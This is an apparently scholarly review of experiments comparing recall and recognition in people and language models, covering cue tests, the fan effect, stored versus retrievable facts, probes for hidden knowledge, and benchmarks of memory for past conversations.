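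The strength account, which had trouble with the human evidence, fits these results well. Both of the model's scores come from the probabilities it gives to words, and recall requires higher ones. Suppose that studying a sentence of 24 words raises the probability of each correct word from 20% to 30%. The whole sentence becomes 1.5^24, or about 17,000, times as likely as before, and its loss falls a good deal. But if some other word has a probability of 40% at the start of the second half, the model will write that word instead, because in this test it always wrote the likeliest one. Further training may also make another word likelier than the correct one while leaving the loss well below its value before study.

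Orhan thinks always taking the most likely word probably makes the recall test too strict, and suggests sampling several completions. None of the 19 models had been further trained to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show how that training affects memory.

### Tulving's comparison with the same cues

In most experiments, recall and recognition tests give people different cues and also ask them to do different things with those cues. Tulving separated these two differences in his 1983 book *Elements of Episodic Memory* by using the same cues for both tests. Some cues were words from the study list. Others were unstudied words that were associated with a studied word, rhymed with one, or were unrelated to the list. In the recognition test, people said whether the cue had been on the list. In the recall test, they tried to give a list word that went with the cue, which could be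 the cue itself.

*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) repeated this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights. The list had 48 common words, and each test used 32 cues, eight of each type. In the immediate test, every prompt contained the whole list and one cue. In the delayed test, the first message of a chat contained the list, and the cues followed one by one. The table gives the share of cues that people or the model called old, and the share for which they gave a word from the list.

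| Cue | People, "old" | People, recalled | Model, "old" | Model, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate test** | | | | |
| Studied word | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Associate | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Rhyme | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Unrelated word | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |
| **Delayed test** | | | | |
| Studied word | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Associate | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
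| Rhyme | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0 |

People did a little worse at recall than at recognition even when the cue was the answer itself. Tulving preferred to explain this, as the strength account does, by a higher threshold for recall. The pattern reversed when the cue was an associate of a studied word. People seldom mistook the associate for a studied word, but it often reminded them of one.

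Mistral made no errors on the immediate recognition test, yet it gave a list word for only 46% of the studied cues. Poor memory is probably not the reason, since the answer was in the prompt twice, once in the list and once as the cue. The instructions asked for a list word strongly associated with the cue, and a model could easily take that to mean a different word. In the delayed test, Chauvet found that Mistral mostly answered studied cues with good associates, whether or not they were on the list, so it seems to have treated the task as word association.

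On the delayed recognition test, the model called 46% of the studied words old and 41% of the unrelated ones. The z-scores of these rates are −0.10 and −0.23, so d-prime, the difference between them, is about 0.13. People called 71% of the studied words old and 18% of the unrelated ones, with z-scores of 0.55 and −0.92, so their d-prime is 1.47. The model also called rhymes old more often than studied words, so it was close to guessing.

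This collapse is strange, because earlier messages normally stay in the context of a chat. Chauvet also asked the model for the first word on the list, the second, and so on up to the twentieth. In the immediate version it generally got the first four or five right. In the delayed version it got none, and in one run it answered with fruits unrelated to the list. Chauvet suggests that associations from the model's original training had outweighed its memory of the list. But a model would also answer like this if the software had dropped the first message from the chat, and the results fit both explanations.

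The 40% recall from associates does not show that the list was available. Chauvet got some of the associates by asking the same model what went with each studied word, so the model could often produce the studied word by association alone.

The experiment used only one small model, one list and one wording of the instructions, which is not enough to show that language models recall worse than they recognize. It does show that the immediate recognition score would have been misleading by itself, because the model scored perfectly with the list in the same prompt but answered almost at random a few messages later.

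### Facts that share a person or a place

Language models can make recognition errors even when the studied list is in the prompt. Recognition is harder when the foils overlap with the studied material, as psychologists know from the fan effect, which John Anderson identified in 1974. In fan experiments, people study facts such as "The actor is in the airport", and the fan of a person or place is the number of studied facts that mention it. When the fan is larger, people make more errors and take longer to accept studied facts and reject unstudied ones.

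Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on lists of 32 such facts. They made the foils by recombining people and places from the list, so only the pairings were new. For example, a foil might put the actor in the pharmacy when the list had put the lawyer there. GPT-4 answered 99.1% of the questions correctly when each person and place appeared in one fact, and 91.5% when each appeared in two.

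That experiment put all 64 questions in one prompt, with the 32 studied facts first and the 32 foils after them. A model that detected this pattern could have answered every question correctly by saying "yes" to the first half and "no" to the second, without checking the list.

A 2026 revision of the paper tests much larger fans, from 1 to 20, with made-up names for the objects and places. Each of the five runs used 980 facts. Besides counting answers, Cao and colleagues calculated a log-odds score, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of answering "old" to the probability of answering "new". A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a score of 2.2 means "old" is about nine times as likely. The score works like the familiarity signal in signal detection theory, with 0 as the criterion, and can show a foil getting closer to the criterion before the model's answer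 changes.

The hit rate stayed between 0.970 and 0.988 at every fan. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.169 to 0.525, so at the largest fan the model accepted more than half of the facts it had never seen. Taking the hit rate as 0.98 throughout, d-prime falls from about 3.0 to 2.0, which is still good. With a d-prime of 2.0, equal bell curves and a criterion halfway between them, the model would have judged 84% of both studied facts and foils correctly. Its actual average at the largest fan was about 73%, partly because it said "old" too often.

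Cao and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation. In Anderson's theory, ACT-R, activation from each person or place is limited and spreads across all the facts linked to it, so a larger fan should weaken the studied facts and lower the hit rate. In global-matching theories such as SAM, a test sentence's partial matches to the studied facts add up. If the list puts the actor in 20 places and 20 people in the bank, "The actor is in the bank" partly matches 40 studied facts even if the list never paired the two. A larger fan should then raise false alarms while hits stay high. The results fit global matching better, although a hit rate this close to 1 could hide some weakening of the studied facts.

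### False memories of related words

In another test, Cao and colleagues used lists that make people remember words they never saw. A typical list contains *hot*, *snow*, *warm*, *winter* and *ice*, but not *cold*. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott found in 1995 that people said they had seen missing words like *cold* about as often as words they had studied.

GPT-4 studied eight lists of 15 words and then judged 48 words. It recognized every studied word, but it also called 11.4% of the missing words and 5.3% of other unstudied words old. Cao and colleagues describe this as closely matching the human effect. The effect is in the same direction but differs in size, since 11.4% is far below the model's hit rate of 100%. The two smaller models they tested, both open-weight, never called the missing words old.

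### The claim that models recall better than they recognize

Cao and colleagues also wrote that language models make humanlike errors on recognition tasks while their recall remains nearly perfect. This would be the opposite of the usual result with people and would contradict Orhan, who found recognition easier than recall.

But every test that Cao and colleagues describe is an old/new recognition test, and the model never has to write out what it studied. For the facts about people and places, they define "recall accuracy" as the share of all yes/no answers that are correct. For the word lists, they use "recall" to mean the hit rate, as search engine developers do. The nearly perfect recall is therefore a high hit rate, and the recognition errors are mostly false alarms. The results show a difference between studied items and foils within one kind of test, but they don't show whether models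 recall better than they recognize.

The difference is real, and the most likely explanation is that the studied item is still in the context. The model can compare the words of a question with every earlier word in the prompt. A studied item has an exact copy there but a foil does not, so the model has to identify the foil as new from the absence of a copy.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found evidence for this with a simpler task. They gave six models a list of half the members of a category, such as birds, and measured the probability that each model would say a particular bird was present in the list or absent from it. Two of the models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less sure that a bird was absent if it was typical, such as a robin, than if it was unusual. Typicality had no such effect for birds in the list.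 Roberts and colleagues compare this to searching a deck for a card. Someone who finds the card is certain it is there, but someone who doesn't might have overlooked it, especially if it is an ordinary one.

Copying would also explain why meaning had so little effect on GPT-4's accuracy. People find nonsense harder to remember than words, but when Cao and colleagues replaced words like *library* with strings like *s3mc01m*, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. A string of random characters is as easy to match as a word if the original is still in the context.

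### Ten tasks for people and models

If the copying explanation is right, models should do much worse when the studied text is gone. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) test this in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, although their aim was to make models forget as people do. They want to use models as stand-ins for people, such as students, and a simulated student that remembers everything would not help much in planning a lesson.

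Fifty people and nine models did ten memory tasks. In the word recognition task, words appeared one at a time and people said whether each had appeared before. The task ended after three errors, and the score was the number of correct answers, up to 100. In the story task, people read a story for five minutes and then wrote down as much as they could. The score measured how similar their version was to the original, with a maximum of 1. Other tasks included repeating strings of digits, following who had moved to which city, and answering questions about a map.

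With the normal instructions, the models did far better than people on most tasks. All nine models repeated 20 digits, the longest string in the test, while people averaged about seven. Eight of the nine scored 100 in word recognition.

Wang and colleagues then had each model take notes and answer from the notes alone. The notes had four slots, since people can hold about four chunks of information in working memory. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

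| Task | People | GPT-5.4, text in context | GPT-5.4, notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest string of digits (maximum 20) | 6.9 | 20 | 19 |
| Word recognition (maximum 100) | 34.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Story recall (maximum 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Questions on a factual passage (maximum 10) | 7.1 | 10 | 9.5 |

Word recognition fell from perfect to below the human average, and story recall fell to just above it. Without the text, the model had no exact copy to find. But the instructions also told the model to behave like a real, imperfect person, so the drop doesn't measure lost information alone. They told it to put no more than three items from a sequence in each slot, or 12 digits in all. GPT-5.4 managed 19, so it must have ignored that limit.

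Telling models to imitate a person with limited memory worked less well. Most went on repeating all 20 digits. When models did make mistakes, the mistakes were unlike human ones. In 87% of their wrong answers, the string had the right length but one or two digits were changed, compared with 55% of people's. A person who forgets part of a phone number usually loses a run of digits, whereas the models apparently had the whole string and altered it.

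On this benchmark, the strongest models score near the maximum in both recall and recognition when the text is in the context. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 100 on word recognition, and they scored 0.94 and nearly 1.00, respectively, on story recall. The benchmark cannot show whether recall is better than recognition, in either people or models, because the two tasks use different material and scales.

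### Which passage came first

Exact copying doesn't help in remembering when something happened. A reader might recognize two passages from a novel and still be unsure which came first. In *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested memory for order by asking which passage appeared earlier in each of some 36,000 pairs from nine books. Despite the title, the test doesn't measure recall in the psychologists' sense, since the question includes both passages. It also differs from ordinary recognition because both passages come from the book, so a feeling of familiarity can't show which came first.

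For a human comparison, Pink and colleagues recruited 155 people on the reading site Goodreads who had recently finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. These readers took the test an average of 7.5 days after finishing the book. The researchers also used the test to compare three places where a model can hold information, by putting the books into the models' weights through training, into the context, or into an outside store that the system searched.

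| Who took the test | Correct (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| People, 50-word passages | 64% |
| People, 20-word passages | 56% |
| Models with no access to the book | 49–57% |
| Models after training on the books | No clear improvement |
| Models with an excerpt containing both passages | 56–95% |
| Models with two passages found by search | 55–67% |

People did best when the passages were far apart, reaching 76% for 50-word passages separated by more than 25,000 words. Most models scored 77% or more when the excerpt was short. With excerpts of 10,000 to 20,000 words, the best model's score fell from 95% to 79%, and another's fell from 89% to 56%. So a model may fail to use the text in its context when there is a lot of it.

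The excerpts kept the book's order, but the search system put the best match first. When the system found the right passages and presented them in the book's order, one small model was right about 90% of the time.

Orhan's models recognized sentences after studying them once, but the two models that Pink and colleagues trained on whole books could not tell which of two passages came first. These results are compatible because training lowers the loss on both passages, which can show that a model has studied them but not which is earlier. Pink's models also studied the books in chunks of 5,000 words, so they never had two distant passages in context together. The experiment tested only one training method, on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, so whether another method would preserve order is an open question.

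### Whether the model understood the instructions

People taking a memory test usually understand what to do, but Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, points out that we can't assume this of a chatbot. A chatbot that does badly may have misunderstood the task. The training that turns a language model into a chatbot is also largely undisclosed, and its effects are hard to separate from those of memory.

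Janik tested GPT-J without memory instructions. The model received a list such as "Paul has a guitar. Ann has a bike", then some unrelated text, and then the start of a sentence, "Paul has a". The answer counted as correct if the model gave *guitar* a higher probability than any other noun. This is cued recall, but the model only has to continue the text.

In Janik's experiments, GPT-J recalled the first and last facts in a list of 20 better than those in the middle, as people do with word lists. Extra facts about the same people hurt recall much more than filler of similar length, which was "Humpty Dumpty" repeated many times. Unlike people, GPT-J recalled the facts poorly immediately after the list and improved as the filler grew to about ten repetitions. Janik thinks most of the humanlike effects come from the training text, which people have written in ways that suit their own memories.

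Cao and colleagues found no effect of position with GPT-4, but the model recognized every word on its lists. The lists were too easy to show whether position matters, so this result does not contradict Janik's finding of more errors in the middle.

Several of the prompted experiments support the objection. Pink and colleagues found that models not trained to follow instructions scored at chance on the sequence-order test, and they attributed the scores to that lack of training. Mistral seems to have answered a different question when given Chauvet's recall questions.

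In one task from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, models had to say whether each letter matched the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights scored 0 with all three sets of instructions. Even random guessing should get some answers right, so this score points to a problem with the instructions or the answer format. The same model scored 0.85 when it worked from its own notes. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, went from 0.32 to 0.62 when the instructions described how a person would take the test, although the letters were of the same kind.

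The objection that a model may have misunderstood the task matters much more for low scores than for high ones. Such a model will not repeat 20 digits correctly by accident, but it can easily fail a test on material it could have reproduced. The objection therefore casts doubt on low recall scores from small models, but not on high hit rates for facts in the prompt. False alarms are somewhere in between. If GPT-4 accepts a fact because it has read "Is the actor in the bank?" as a question about plausibility, the error is not a memory error. But that would not explain why false alarms rose with the fan, since the instructions were the same at every fan.

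Reading probabilities directly, as Janik and Orhan did, avoids the problem, but a researcher comparing probabilities may get more out of the model than a user gets by asking it. A model can have a lower loss on a studied sentence than on a foil and still answer "Have you seen this before?" incorrectly.

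## Facts learned in training, produced or recognized

If someone asks a chatbot without internet access which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it may name the wrong band. Its weights may hold nothing about the gig, or they may hold the fact but the model may fail to retrieve it from this question. The same model might answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig.

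A language model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't reach it. An accuracy score counts both cases as errors, although they call for different remedies. More training data or a larger model can fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but neither will necessarily help with a fact that is already there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test to tell the cases apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which calls the first an empty shelf and the second a lost key.

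### Ten probes for one fact

Calderon and colleagues collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, a major source of training text, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten probes for each. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

| Probe | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
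| Question in context | The same opening, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question (two wordings) | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two wordings) | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |
| Direct multiple choice (two wordings) | The direct question, with Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr as options | Bobby Paterson |
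| Reverse multiple choice (two wordings) | The reverse question, with Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as options | Love and Money |

The model answers each probe eight times and passes if more than half of the answers that can be graded are right. It counts as having stored the fact if it passes at least one of the first two probes, which it must answer without reasoning first. It counts as able to recall the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The multiple-choice probes measure recognition and don't affect either classification.

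Suppose a model completes the article correctly in all eight attempts and usually names Paterson when asked the direct questions, but names Love and Money in only two of eight attempts at each reverse question. It has stored the fact but can't recall it directly. Calderon and colleagues then let the model reason before it answers. If it passes all four questions, they class the fact as recalled only with reasoning. Otherwise, they class it as a recall failure. A model that fails the first two probes has not stored the fact, though it may still work out the answer by reasoning.

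The storage test is a cued-recall test with a strong cue. The cue is the opening of the article, about 100 words much like what the model read in training, and the principle of encoding specificity implies that it should be among the most effective cues. It also names the other three members of the band, which could help a model with only a partial memory. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that a model could not guess from the text, but "stored" here still means only that the model can supply the answer when it sees the surrounding passage.

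### What 13 models had stored and could recall

Thirteen models gave more than 4 million answers in all. The table shows the percentage of facts in each class for five of the models. Each row adds up to slightly less than 100 because the models sometimes reached a fact by reasoning when they had not stored it.

| Model | Not stored | Stored, never recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
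|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. However, Gemini 3 Pro had stored but failed to directly recall about 26% of the facts, and GPT-5 about 34%. In the Gemma family, larger models had stored far more facts, but their recall failures did not decrease in the same way.

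Some of this gap comes from the scoring rules, because a model needs to pass only one of two probes to show storage but all four to show recall. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each probe of either type. It would pass at least one storage probe for 99% of facts but all four recall probes for only 66%. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which would shrink the artificial gap but not eliminate it.

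Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have mostly stored rare facts but have trouble recalling them. However, the model would also get recall scores of about 85% and 63% if it independently passed each question 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% of the time for rare ones. Rare facts are clearly harder to recall, but the 21-point difference exaggerates how much harder each question is.

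The results on reverse questions are better evidence, because the rule is the same for both formats. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and both reverse questions for 74%. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse. When the models could choose from four options, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and Yona (2026) therefore call the reversal curse a recall problem in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the work, whereas some researchers have taken it to mean that models learn a fact in only one direction.

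That conclusion depends on the foils. In the Love and Money example, a model can reject Friends Again without knowing anything about the band, because the question says that former members of Friends Again formed a new band. Two of the foils for the direct question, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, are a guitarist and a drummer, so a model that knows this has to choose only between Paterson and Cunningham. If foils for reverse questions are generally easier to reject, they would hide some of the difficulty of the reverse direction.

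### What reasoning adds

Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained about 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

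It isn't obvious why reasoning should help with a question like this, since there is nothing to calculate. Models trained to reason were right more consistently, which would not happen if reasoning only made answers more varied and so more likely to include a right one by luck. Answers did become less consistent in the Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues only told to think step by step.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two other reasons why reasoning helps models recall facts. First, the additional computation evidently helps, even when the extra text has no useful content. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think" repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Second, related facts that the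 model mentions while reasoning help it answer. They collected these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This short list restored most of the benefit of reasoning.

A model can write its own cues, much as someone trying to remember a person's name might think about where they met. But the cues may be false, and when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

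*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and concluded that they don't reason as well as they could on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts inside the models instead of relying on what they wrote. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who made a product or wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it had not come up. They then scored every answer and measured knowledge as

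K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Researchers can score an answer by the probability that the model will write it. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities.

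For example, they asked Gemma 2 which company produced the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

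Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, *Volvo* is above three of the wrong answers and *Volvo Buses* is above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives a K of 5/8, higher than for writing the answers but lower than for the probe.

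K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other scores across the three models, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only the cases in which the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the right one a probability below 1%.

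This recognition test is demanding because the foils are the model's own mistakes, and there can be many more than three. But the probe did the recognizing, and users have no access to it. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions of the same four types, so it can't have learned the tested facts, though it might have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like. The models were also small. When the probe picked the best of the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among them.

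Looser criteria give much larger estimates. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, checked whether the right answer appeared among the tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) that a model ranked as most likely. Llama 3 ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions and in its top five for 57.9%. But a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so *land* would count for Poland, Finland and Portland. The 57.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many facts the model had stored.

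### Supplying the start of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested how much of an answer a model needs before it can produce the rest. They gave 16 open-weight models questions, each with the first token of the right answer, and let the models continue. They left out questions with single-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer.

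The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights got 3,058 questions wrong without the cue. The cue corrected 47% of those errors but turned 4% of the model's right answers wrong. A random first token made every model worse, so the benefit did not come simply from starting the answer for the model.

The cue also provides information about the answer. If someone knows only that the 1900 Olympics took place in a large European city, the letter P may be enough to guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They cued each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer, which could not begin a correct answer. They matched the two tokens by how likely the model had been to choose them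 without a cue. If the cue provided only information, the model should continue a wrong start as confidently as a right one.

Models changed their original answer about equally often after a right start and a wrong one. But all four models tested continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. If this is treated as a two-choice recognition test, 65% corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.5, so the models could distinguish right starts from wrong ones only weakly. The sample was hard because Sok and colleagues used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's own leading choices.

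They also compared the cue with ordinary reasoning. When the larger Llama model reasoned, it found the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts for 62% of the errors that the cue corrected and 47% of all its errors. The model could therefore produce many of the facts without a cue, but the difference between 62% and 47% is too small to show that every corrected error was a recall failure.

A model may also fail to recognize a correct start that a search has found. When Sok and colleagues had the smaller Llama model try 36 possible first characters, the results included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually ranked its own wrong start higher.

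### How training produces the gap

Nobody outside the companies that train the strongest models knows how often a given fact appeared in the training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten sentences about each fact and tested them as training went on. One question asked for the cure, which psychologists would call cued recall. Others asked whether a particular medicine was the cure, which they would call yes/no recognition.

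The models learned to judge answers correctly before they could produce them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off higher. Orhan's models had shown a similar order of learning and forgetting with sentences. Judging is plausibly easier because a yes/no answer is a single choice between two options, while producing the name of a medicine requires a series of correct choices from the model's whole vocabulary.

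A third experiment trained the models on new sentences in which a different medicine cured the disease. The models soon named the new medicine, but when asked about each medicine, they identified both the old and the new one as the cure. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer had become wrong. A model can therefore "recognize" an outdated fact because it was once true in its training data.

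GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem with pop charts. They rejected random songs from the top ten more often than songs that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

Davidson and colleagues also tested these models on sports results and found a clear gap between production and recognition for older ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and each asks the model to check their version. If the two judgments are independent, the model will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2% of the time. If it guessed whenever it accepted both or neither, it would choose Alice's score 84% of the time, or 68% after correcting for guessing. This is still higher than the 50% of scores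 it produced correctly, though here Alice supplied the right score.

Asking for more reasoning effort did not meaningfully help the models produce these facts. This does not contradict Calderon and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning. Useful cues may also be harder to find for a score or a lottery number than for the name of a band.

The experiment is limited because Davidson and colleagues added the facts to models that had already finished their main training, and used short, clear sentences that are easier to learn from than most text on the web.

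*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a similar loss after training a model for a specialist field. The model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests used different questions from the trivia test, so the comparison alone can't show that the model still recognized the facts it could no longer produce.

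### Recognizing a word without having stored it

In *Knowing Without Naming* (November 2026), Xia, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether recognizing an answer means that a model has stored it. They gave six open-weight models definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words and asked for each one. A word counted as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts, which happened for 15% to 29% of the English words, depending on the model. The models then tried to pick the word from four options, shown in four different orders. For every failed word that a model recognized in at most one order, there were about 11 that a model recognized in at least three.

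A model might pass this test by choosing the option that best fits the definition, even if it had never stored the word. Xia and colleagues checked this by replacing the right word with the most plausible wrong one, and the models chose this decoy 28% to 41% of the time. With the right word restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Knowing the word itself can account for at most this difference. The rest of the models' accuracy may come from how well a plausible option fits the definition.

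Xia and colleagues put more weight on a test without options, in which they supplied the first letter of an English word or the first character of a Chinese one. One model kept answering *isolationism* to a definition of *unilateralism*. Given the first letter *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. It never answered correctly when given a wrong letter or when it tried again without one. On words the models had failed to produce, the correct hint raised the success rate by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, compared with trying again without a hint.

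The letter also rules out *isolationism*, so the model may have searched a smaller set of words instead of recalling one it had already singled out. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't separate these explanations. But they found that first letters almost never led models to produce made-up words, which suggests the models were not simply building a word to fit the definition and the letter.

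All three groups compare their results to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person feels sure of knowing a word but can't produce it. Calderon and colleagues call the resemblance suggestive but don't claim that models have humanlike cognitive processes. Sok and colleagues describe it as an analogy that motivated their experiment, not as evidence of a shared mechanism. A token can also reveal more than the first sound of a word does, since it may contain several letters.

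Xia and colleagues reject the comparison more firmly. In an earlier study, people who had failed to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions then chose the right one from four options 33.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The models recognized far more of the words they had failed to produce. People also know when they are in a tip-of-the-tongue state, but the models' reports of being in one did not distinguish the words they could recognize from those they couldn't. The models' expressed confidence predicted whether they would produce the right word no better than chance, while measures calculated from the models themselves did separate failures from successes.

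## Question tests of memory for past conversations

A user who tells a chatbot in March that she is training for a marathon may expect it to remember this in June. The model's weights don't contain the fact, so the model has to get it from the earlier conversation, either in its context or through a memory system. Researchers usually test this kind of memory by asking a question that an earlier conversation answers and scoring the reply.

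### One question from start to score

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions that test memory for past conversations. One is "How many hours do I work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons?" The answer, 50, combines two of the user's statements, that he works 40 hours in an average week and that he works 10 more during peak campaigns.

A language model first wrote a description of an imaginary user's life. Human experts then wrote the question and split its answer into the two statements. Two models held a separate conversation for each statement, one playing the user and the other the assistant. The model playing the user had instructions to reveal the fact indirectly, so the user mentions his longer hours while asking for help with a résumé. The researchers edited the conversations, marked where each statement appeared, and hid the two conversations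 among unrelated ones. The short version of the test has about 50 conversations per question, or 115,000 tokens, and the long version has 500 conversations.

The system being tested receives the conversations one at a time, in order, and stores what it can before it receives the question. A typical memory system compares the question with each stored exchange and puts the five or ten closest matches into the context of a model, which writes the answer. If the search finds only the statement about the average week, the model will probably answer 40.

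Another model grades the reply, because a correct reply can be worded in different ways, such as "fifty" or "about 50 hours". This model is given the question, the expected answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply is correct. In a check by Wu and colleagues, their grading model agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

Grading can be much worse on hard questions. *Route to Remember* examined 97 questions from another test that all five of its methods had failed, and found that 53% of the failures were genuine errors. For 34%, the expected answer included details that nobody could have worked out from the marked evidence, and for 11% the grader rejected a reply that contained the expected answer word for word. Questions that every method fails are bound to include a larger share of faulty ones, so these figures don't apply to the whole test.

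### Scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo, published in 2024, is the other standard test. Language models generated its conversations from fixed personalities and timelines of events. The conversations are between two people, whereas those in LongMemEval are between a user and an assistant. The version that researchers generally use has 10 conversations, each spread over 19 to 32 sessions, and 1,986 questions (*Omni-SimpleMem*, 2026). Some questions need one fact, others need facts from several sessions or the date of an event, and some have no answer.

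LoCoMo's original scoring counted the words a reply shared with the expected answer, which penalizes correct replies that use different words. Many researchers now use a grading model instead. They also often leave out the unanswerable questions, so two LoCoMo scores may not come from the same set of questions.

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 61% of LongMemEval's questions correctly when its context held the whole short history. By August 2026, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reported 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo with its own memory system, and called both tests nearly saturated.

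Scores like these depend on both the memory system and the answering model. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems, with the same model, GPT-6 Luna, storing memories and answering questions for each. It also tested the model with the complete history and no memory system.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval, short version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 84.2% | 65.8% |
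| MemoryOS | 56.2% | 53.0% |
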